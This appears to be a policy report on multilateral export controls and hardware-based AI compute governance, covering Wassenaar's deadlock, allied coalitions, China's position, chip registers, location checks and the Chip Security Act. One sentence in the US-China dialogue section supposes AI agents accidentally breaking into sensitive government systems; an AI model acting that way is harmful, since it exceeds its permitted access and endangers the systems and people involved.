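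China's mineral controls have given Beijing a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on Chinese products, SIPRI reports. Importers have also expressed concern about how much they must tell Chinese officials in licence applications, which can include photographs of production lines, according to SIPRI's April backgrounder.

### Wassenaar's deadlock

Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, cooperation with it became much harder. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime could not agree on public statements that year. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* reports that Wassenaar's members still accepted new entries in December 2022, including certain electric motors for submarines and technology for supersonic flight. But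 Russian vetoes have since blocked several major proposals, including controls on quantum computers and advanced chips.

Russia has an obvious motive for vetoing new Wassenaar entries. EU sanctions ban sales to Russia of everything on the EU's dual-use list, which normally follows the regimes' lists, so agreeing to a new entry would add to the sanctions against Russia itself. This does not prove why Russian diplomats voted as they did, but it explains the vetoes without reference to China or self-sufficiency.

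The Australia Group provides a comparison, because Russia has no veto there. It recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA, lowering the threshold from 1,500 to 500 bases (the chemical units of DNA) in a continuous chain. By contrast, National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes how many of the changes that came through Wassenaar relaxed existing limits. Members removed underwater cameras and lights from the list and raised the thresholds for industrial lasers and batteries. The comparison is rough, since governments may find it easier to agree about biological weapons than about chips with an enormous civilian market.

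Even without a hostile member, changing a control list often takes two to four years. In 2022, Brockmann expected proposals on quantum technology and 3D printing to need more time regardless of relations between Russia and the West, partly because officials struggle to write technical limits that will not soon be out of date. The United States then reduced its own involvement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

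The deadlock also began too late to explain why the United States acted outside the regimes. Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wassenaar's members say the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, so it was never well suited to controls aimed at China. At a US Senate hearing in 2000, an American official testified that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar considered China an important market rather than a threat.

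The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions. Its members updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic materials at their December 2025 meeting, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also found small updates across the regimes in 2025 and no serious attempt to dismantle them. Governments can still maintain the old lists together, but they have had to add controls on the most contested technologies outside the regimes.

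### Matching lists among allies

WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials began discussing in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia from Wassenaar or continue without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Formal expulsion looks almost impossible because every decision needs consensus, and Russia was still a member at the end of 2025.

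The allies instead adopted similar controls under their own laws, often based on proposals they had already discussed in Wassenaar. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and the equipment used to build them. It offered licence exceptions to countries with comparable controls, including Japan, Britain and the Netherlands. These exceptions gave other governments a reason to copy the American rules.

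The European Commission could add an item to the EU control list only if the member states had accepted an international commitment to control it. Six member states, including France and Germany, therefore passed national controls first. In May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted such commitments, even though Wassenaar had not adopted the items. The Commission could then create a separate "500 series" of EU entries, which took effect late that year. The Commission describes the latest additions as commitments accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports, although the arrangement never agreed to them.

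The first EU entry for advanced chips began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, so it did not cover Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992. An update in force since 20 November 2026 adds data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The update covers the A100, which has a density of 6.0, but not the H20, which has a density of 2.9. The EU and American lists are now similar but not identical. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5 would fall in the most restricted American group but would not be on the EU list.

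Few leading AI chips come from European companies, so the new entries for chipmaking equipment probably matter more. They include tools for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography and machines for cleaning individual wafers. The new entries also extend the EU's ban on sales to Russia, so Russia's vetoes only delayed these restrictions. Countries outside the EU also copy the list. Norway is expected to follow the 2026 update, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

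### Whether small coalitions work better

The case for coalitions is strongest where a few companies in friendly countries make an essential machine. Their governments can act without Russia's consent or the agreement of dozens of states that make nothing comparable. They can also act quickly. The EU had quantum controls a little over a year after the United States did, which is less time than a regime often needs to change a list. This comparison somewhat overstates the coalition's speed, because officials had already worked on the proposals in Wassenaar.

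Quantum computing has tested this approach. Many quantum computers need dilution refrigerators, which cool their processors almost to absolute zero. The leading manufacturers are Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain. Britain refused Oxford Instruments an export licence, but a Beijing research institute reportedly got its refrigerators from Bluefors before Finland had fully implemented its controls. This comes from a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*.

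Britain and Finland both belong to Wassenaar, but this did not prevent the sale because they did not have the same control in place at the same time. The matching European lists now make a similar sale less likely, which is good evidence for the coalition method.

The same technology also shows the main weakness of multilateral controls, because even perfect cooperation among existing suppliers would not have stopped a new one from appearing. Within two years of the first Western controls, two Chinese organisations had begun factory production of refrigerators developed in China. The study attributes faster Chinese development partly to the incentives that controls create. It does not establish how well the machines work or how much of the development was already under way before the controls, so it is only suggestive evidence that denial prompts self-sufficiency.

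A coalition can also leave important suppliers outside. Russia and China produce some of the world's silicon-28, a purified form of silicon that certain quantum computers need. According to the study, controls on ordinary lasers and electronics, which many countries make, would probably raise costs and cause delays without cutting China off. Smaller groups also lose the help of countries that make few advanced goods but that many goods pass through. A coalition member can lawfully export a machine that then reaches a restricted buyer through one of those countries.

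Supporters of new arrangements often point to the sanctions that a group of Western states quickly imposed on Russia in 2022. Mariani reports that EU controls reduced exports to Russia by 54% compared with 2021. That is a large effect, but the figure does not measure how much military technology still reached Russia through other countries.

Brockmann objects that critics who call the regimes outdated often confuse two aims. The regimes were set up to slow the spread of weapons to any state that might misuse them, while the newer coalitions also want to preserve a lead over particular rivals. A small group may be better at controlling a chipmaking machine, but stopping the spread of chemical weapons requires cooperation from almost every state. SIPRI adds that proposals to replace the regimes have gained little support. Coalitions can probably add to the regimes for technologies with few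 suppliers, if the United States keeps working with its partners. The MATCH Act, the bill before Congress on chipmaking equipment, would press allies to follow American restrictions, but some American observers expect that to fail without serious negotiations.

### China outside the Arrangement

It is unclear whether China has asked to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI reports that it applied, but a diplomatic source in Vienna said that it never did, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star. China and Wassenaar held five rounds of talks, the last in 2008. China did apply to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the regime's members did not admit it.

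China has copied parts of the regimes it does not belong to. Its Export Control Law of 2020 and its dual-use regulations of 2024 brought its control lists closer to theirs, and its justice ministry has said that some Chinese drone controls come from the Wassenaar list. A new supplier outside the regimes may therefore still refuse some buyers. China has the legal power to block a sale of AI chips to a buyer that Western governments also distrust, but it would decide for its own reasons, and it has no regime commitment to consult a Western government that had already refused the buyer.

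China also uses its controls in political disputes. In January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use goods to military users in Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. In April it restricted sales to seven European organisations over arms sales to Taiwan, one day after the EU announced sanctions that affected Chinese companies.

At the United Nations, China has presented itself as a defender of open trade in technology. It sponsored General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 on "peaceful uses" (civilian access to technology), which object to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, responds to the argument that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade. It says that this 1% includes the most advanced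 equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up, and that officials mostly refuse applications from developing countries. The paper also accuses an unnamed country, evidently the United States, of trying to rebuild CoCom.

The paper accepts that every state may control dual-use goods to protect its security, so China can defend its own restrictions with the same argument. Outsiders still have reason to see a contradiction, because China complains about the abuse of export controls while using them to punish other governments. In 2022 China left open the possibility of alternatives to the regimes, but the 2024 resolution suggested only that states might write guiding principles.

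Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that the first resolution passed in committee by 75 votes to 55. The other 63 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote. The vote showed substantial discontent but was far from a general rejection of export controls. Russia was the only Wassenaar member among the 27 co-sponsors listed by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). Developing countries had made similar complaints for decades, so the chip controls cannot be the main source of the grievance.

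States' behaviour is better evidence of the regimes' legitimacy than a vote. India and Mexico were once sceptical of the regimes but joined one or more of them, and Norway and other governments still copy the regimes' control lists. But Wassenaar has admitted no new members since India in 2017, and by the end of 2022 only three states had formally promised to follow the missile regime's rules without joining. SIPRI's warning that using controls for rivalry will undermine the whole system is plausible, but so far the damage is clearer in governments' statements than in the lists they apply.

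SIPRI suggests reconsidering China's applications to join the regimes. Admission would bring in a major supplier and might persuade Beijing to drop some of its broader controls. It would also let China veto new entries on the control lists, including any on chips. Russia has already shown members how a hostile government can use that power. The United States and Japan would probably object to admitting China.

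### How far the lists cover AI models

The regimes have no general control on AI models. Their lists mostly describe physical goods, along with related software and technical knowledge. According to a SIPRI backgrounder on AI and export controls, whether a model is covered depends on two tests. Software can be controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, make or use a listed item. Technical knowledge can be controlled if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list.

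If a company trains a small model on infrared images of warships so that a particular missile can recognise its target, the model probably passes the first test, because the company made it for a listed weapon. A general model that writes software and answers questions might help the missile's designers much more, but its developer did not design it for missiles. The most capable models can therefore be the hardest to fit into the lists. Officials in different countries also interpret the tests differently.

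Both kinds of control normally exempt material in the public domain, which should cover most open-weight models. "Catch-all" rules can cover unlisted software if the buyer wants it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. China is not under a UN arms embargo, so these rules would not stop an ordinary sale to its armed forces unless a government had added stricter ones.

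Governments also disagree about what counts as sending software abroad. Canadian guidance lists cloud access as an example of an export, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls On Software, Transfers In The Cloud, And Artificial Intelligence*. The US Commerce Department departed from its earlier advice in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign use of two Anthropic models. It imposed the requirement in a letter to the company rather than through a multilateral regime.

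In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed a more explicit control in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, described in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export the parameters, source code or design of large models that were trained with at least 10^26 calculations, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten in certain abilities. They would also need a licence to install such a model on machines abroad, though the ministry may make approval automatic for Chinese companies that run their own foreign data centres. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet.

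The Chinese draft exempts technology that developers have already published, so countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would keep access to them. The draft falls under a separate body of Chinese trade law, not the dual-use system that resembles Wassenaar's. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the final rules are not yet in force.

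The regimes have never agreed on a specific control for general AI models, so Chinese developers who publish their models are not eroding one. Publication may reduce the value of chip controls, which are a separate policy. SIPRI suggests that Wassenaar or the EU could list particular sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, and that states could agree which military uses deserve the strictest treatment. The EU could act through its 500 series, but a new Wassenaar entry would need Russia's agreement.

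## Feasibility studies: controlling AI through hardware when there are two chip industries

Many proposals for international limits on AI would count or monitor chips instead of models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for this: large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of power, governments can withhold the chips, and the number of calculations can be measured.

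A second chip industry would have little effect on the first and third reasons. A data centre full of Huawei chips is as visible from a satellite as one full of Nvidia's. But the United States can't withhold chips from a country that can buy them from another seller. As Chinese chipmaking grows, proposals that depend on inspections and reports should therefore hold up better than those that depend on refusing to sell.

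Ansari rates 20 methods of control as usable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research and development, or speculative. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published studies, and no panel of engineers has checked them. Secret work may be further along than those studies show.

### Registers and location checks

A chip register is a list of advanced chips and their owners. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and reports the first sale, and later owners report each transfer. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded owner has to explain. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks a first version would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Ansari rates a register as a near-term option and considers customs data usable now for spotting suspicious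 trade.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. For example, if a data centre had secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 registered chips, an inspector who looked for 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^100). If it had sold only 50, the chance would fall to 39%. Random checks work well against large diversions, which matter most for training a leading model, but they would often miss the handful of chips that a military laboratory wants.

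Belfield's six companies do not include Huawei or SMIC. Because Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, the register would omit few of the world's new chips today, but most of those would be in China, the main target of the controls.

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner claims. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the computer measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and cannot be in a data centre in mainland China.

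A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can cause one. The check also does not identify who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia.

The manufacturer has to give each chip a secure way to identify itself, and Nvidia's H100 already has suitable hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen computers to query the chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The software version is feasible in the near term, but a version that could resist determined tampering still needs research.

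### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Act did not specify how manufacturers should track their chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of its contents differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported supporters as saying that it required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off and accepted some of their existing security practices. The Commerce Department would have had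 a year to write reporting rules and could have waived some of them to protect American competitiveness.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The choice matters because an inventory could be little more than the owner's own list, whereas a location check gives officials a way to test that list.

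Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the same week as the congressional agreement, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The technical objection now looks weak, but a commercial one remains, because some foreign customers may not want a supplier that can tell the US government where their computers are.

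### Data-centre reports and treaty checks

Reporting by data centres needs almost nothing from the chip manufacturer. To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari rates these records as usable now but formal checks on customers' identities as near-term, mainly because companies would have to share information to detect a customer who split a large job among several of them. Cloud records also miss organisations that run their own machines.

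Software has used such records to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be harmless if training runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would find 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 harmless jobs. No one has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

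A treaty between rivals would need stronger checks, because each side would suspect the other's reports. One design would put about 10,000 tiny circuits on every chip to count its calculations and stop it when it reached an authorised limit. At about 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would total 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that circuits this small would leave too little room for protection against tampering. Under another proposal, developers would save regular snapshots during training so that inspectors could repeat short sections and check that the results match. Both ideas still need research.

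Ansari proposes that tampering with the monitoring hardware should leave evidence that an inspector can find, which is the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses when it inspects civilian nuclear sites. The hardware does not have to withstand every attack by a government with its own chip laboratories. Altering thousands of finished chips one at a time would be too slow to be practical, but a government that controlled a chip factory could compromise a whole production run, a danger that is harder to manage when each rival makes its own chips.

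| Proposal | What the chip manufacturer has to do | Readiness in Ansari's ratings | Effect of a second chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Number the chips and report sales | Near-term | Misses chips whose makers do not report |
| Location checks | Let each chip identify itself and reply | Near-term in software | Works only if both industries build it in |
| Data-centre reports | Almost nothing | Usable now for cloud records | Still covers any chip in a country that requires reports |
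| Inspections | Help inspectors to recognise its chips | Usable now | Still works if both governments admit inspectors |
| Meters on chips | Add them to new designs | Needs research | Both industries must add them and trust each other's |

Two trends threaten all five proposals. Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, and training can increasingly be spread across distant sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are tiny compared with the leading ones, so monitoring large data centres remains useful for now.

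### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries access to chips in exchange for verified compliance with safety rules. Belfield models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may supply nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for training and check whether countries followed them. A country that passed could import large quantities of the best AI chips. If a country failed, members would refuse to sell it these chips until it complied.

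Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases: a register, then random audits, then security features on the chips, and only then a refusal to supply countries outside the agency. The later phases assume that agreement members make all the leading chips. This was reasonable in 2024. Many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each nuclear item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

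The offer becomes less attractive as buyers find other suppliers. In a hypothetical case, a government values a steady supply of the best chips at 100 and puts the burden of the safety rules and inspections at 40, so membership is worth 60. It joins if the alternative is no advanced chips. It also joins if another supplier offers weaker chips worth 50 without conditions. Once those chips are worth 70, it no longer joins, and the agreement's members could keep it as a customer only by softening the rules. Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion uses the same logic.

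The second supplier could equip other countries without matching Nvidia's output. Huawei's expected 2026 output, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough to give 17 countries 50,000 each, roughly the basic allowance for most countries under the cancelled AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese customers want all of these chips, but Beijing could decide to give a few foreign governments priority.

Belfield's best reply is that advanced chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. A country that left the agreement would need a supplier whose chips kept improving, and Huawei's are improving more slowly than Nvidia's. Belfield also concedes that the agreement might seem to divide the world unfairly into countries that are allowed the technology and those that aren't.

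China is a harder case. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access to the best chips if it accepted verified rules, but Washington isn't offering that. Another measure that congressional leaders attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted China to have only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, so older chips seem a poor reward for accepting foreign inspectors.

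### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025, soon after the US government said it would let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches, and no public evidence shows that the H20 had either. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

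The Chip Security Act had been introduced only two months earlier and was far from becoming law, so the episode suggests that even a proposal for monitoring can give a government a reason, or an excuse, to favour domestic chips. It is difficult to know which it was, because Beijing also wanted to help Huawei and may have been pressing for a better chip than the H20. If Beijing was looking for an excuse, it would probably have found another.

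Distrust has not ended Chinese purchases. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026. However, the company told investors to expect nothing more and had stopped selling licensed H200s. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the shortage of H200 orders to China's efforts to develop its own chips, not to fear of tracking.

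Nvidia's new tracking requirement will be a better test, because it applies to customers in many countries with no chip industry to protect. These customers currently have few alternatives, and those who fear American monitoring have no obvious reason to trust Huawei's chips.

Chip designers could reduce the suspicion by separating monitoring from control. A chip that proves its location is much less threatening than one that a foreign official can switch off. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models made the fear of a foreign shutdown easy to understand. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative because so many states would refuse to give one government that power. Some designers propose requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, and publishing the design of the security circuits so that buyers can inspect them.

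### When China could make leading chips at scale

Forecasts of Chinese chip independence vary widely, partly because they predict different things. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The earliest date, 2028, is when the government wanted this one machine to make working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, and Epoch AI expects a later date.

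Having a working machine is still far from producing competitive chips in large numbers. In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China was 10 to 15 years behind the West, which would mean it reaches the West's 2024 level between 2034 and 2039. He had an interest in the answer because ASML was arguing against tighter restrictions. Belfield wrote the same year that most assessments put Chinese independence "years if not decades away". In November 2026 Bessent described Chinese chips as "probably many years behind".

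Ansari estimates that by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, chip manufacturing will be too widely spread for a few governments to demand monitoring features. These dates also allow for advances in training across distant sites, and they are judgments not based on a detailed model.

The dates range from 2028 for the first chips from a Chinese machine to the late 2030s for rough parity. It seems plausible that Chinese industry could supply many foreign customers with useful but second-rate chips by the early 2030s. American policy could change these dates, as could a Chinese design that needed less advanced machinery. The MATCH Act, also attached to the defence bill, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. It might slow Chinese factories now and make their owners keener to replace the machines.

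Monitoring features on chips may not arrive in time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's study appeared, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. That range runs from just before the pessimistic date to about two years after it.

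### Three possible futures

| | One dominant supply chain | Two closed supply chains | Two suppliers that cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets conditions for buyers | The United States and its allies | Each supplier, for its own customers | Both, using the same conditions |
| What registers and location checks cover | Nearly all leading chips | Each side's own chips | Chips that either side exports |
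| Main weakness | Buyers want to escape a supplier that can cut them off | Buyers can choose the supplier that asks for less | Each supplier can cheat or block new rules |

The world is still much closer to having one dominant chip supply chain than two separate ones. A single dominant chain makes monitoring technically easiest, but it also gives every dependent country a reason to stop relying on it. Ansari describes a game-theory model in which export controls work best at intermediate strictness, because very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lenient ones allow constant evasion.

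With two closed supply chains, no international body would know how many advanced chips existed. Governments could still estimate the total from satellite images, power use and intelligence, much as researchers now estimate China's share. Chatham House wants several layers of control, including restrictions on what users may ask a model, so that anyone who evades one layer still faces the others. But it warns that purely national controls leave gaps between jurisdictions, and two closed supply chains would create a very large one. Separate supply chains might still ease one source of tension, because neither side could cut off the other's chips.

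Two cooperating suppliers would face a version of Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma. If Washington required safety inspections and Beijing did not, Huawei would win customers from Nvidia, and vice versa. The suppliers could adopt a "no undercut" rule like those in most control regimes. They would also have to detect secret sales, perhaps by letting the same inspectors visit data centres that use either country's chips.

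### The American-Soviet precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear exports. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, the two superpowers began meeting with Canada, Britain, France, Japan and West Germany in London. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common export guidelines in 1978.

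A second chip supply chain doesn't make joint control impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate nuclear industries, so neither could control the world's supply by itself. But both preferred that other countries not get the bomb, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines they agreed to placed no limits on their own arsenals. In 1977 Soviet officials even alerted Washington to apparent preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa.

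Still, cooperation was limited and slow. France and West Germany were selling sensitive nuclear technology abroad, so the guidelines called for "restraint" in such sales instead of a ban. The group held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991.

Joint control is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. American chip policy is aimed at China, the other supplier, whereas the nuclear guidelines mainly restricted third countries. Thousands of companies want AI chips, far more than the few governments that bought reactors. A country that both suppliers refused could still download an open-weight model and run it on chips it already had. No AI event has frightened the American and Chinese governments about the same third country, as India's nuclear test frightened the American and Soviet governments.

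The precedent best supports a modest agreement in which Washington and Beijing would attach the same conditions to large chip sales to other countries, without inspecting each other's military computers. Registers, data-centre reports and visits could support much of this agreement before meters on chips are ready. A treaty that limited American and Chinese AI training would need far more intrusive checks.

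### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, shortly before a summit in Washington, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel might help if AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government now has a clear way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

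The governments had not published a definition of an incident or said who would answer a call. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent described the plans again on 10 November but did not say whether the channel was working. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

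Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington filed its remote-access rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

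Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without explaining what they would be. At the same summit he had promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an agency like Belfield's, though perhaps not a deal between two governments.

None of these commitments concerns chip exports, so they are much weaker than the nuclear guidelines. But they show that the two governments can discuss shared dangers while restricting each other's trade, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. An incident channel could also give officials some practice exchanging sensitive information. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
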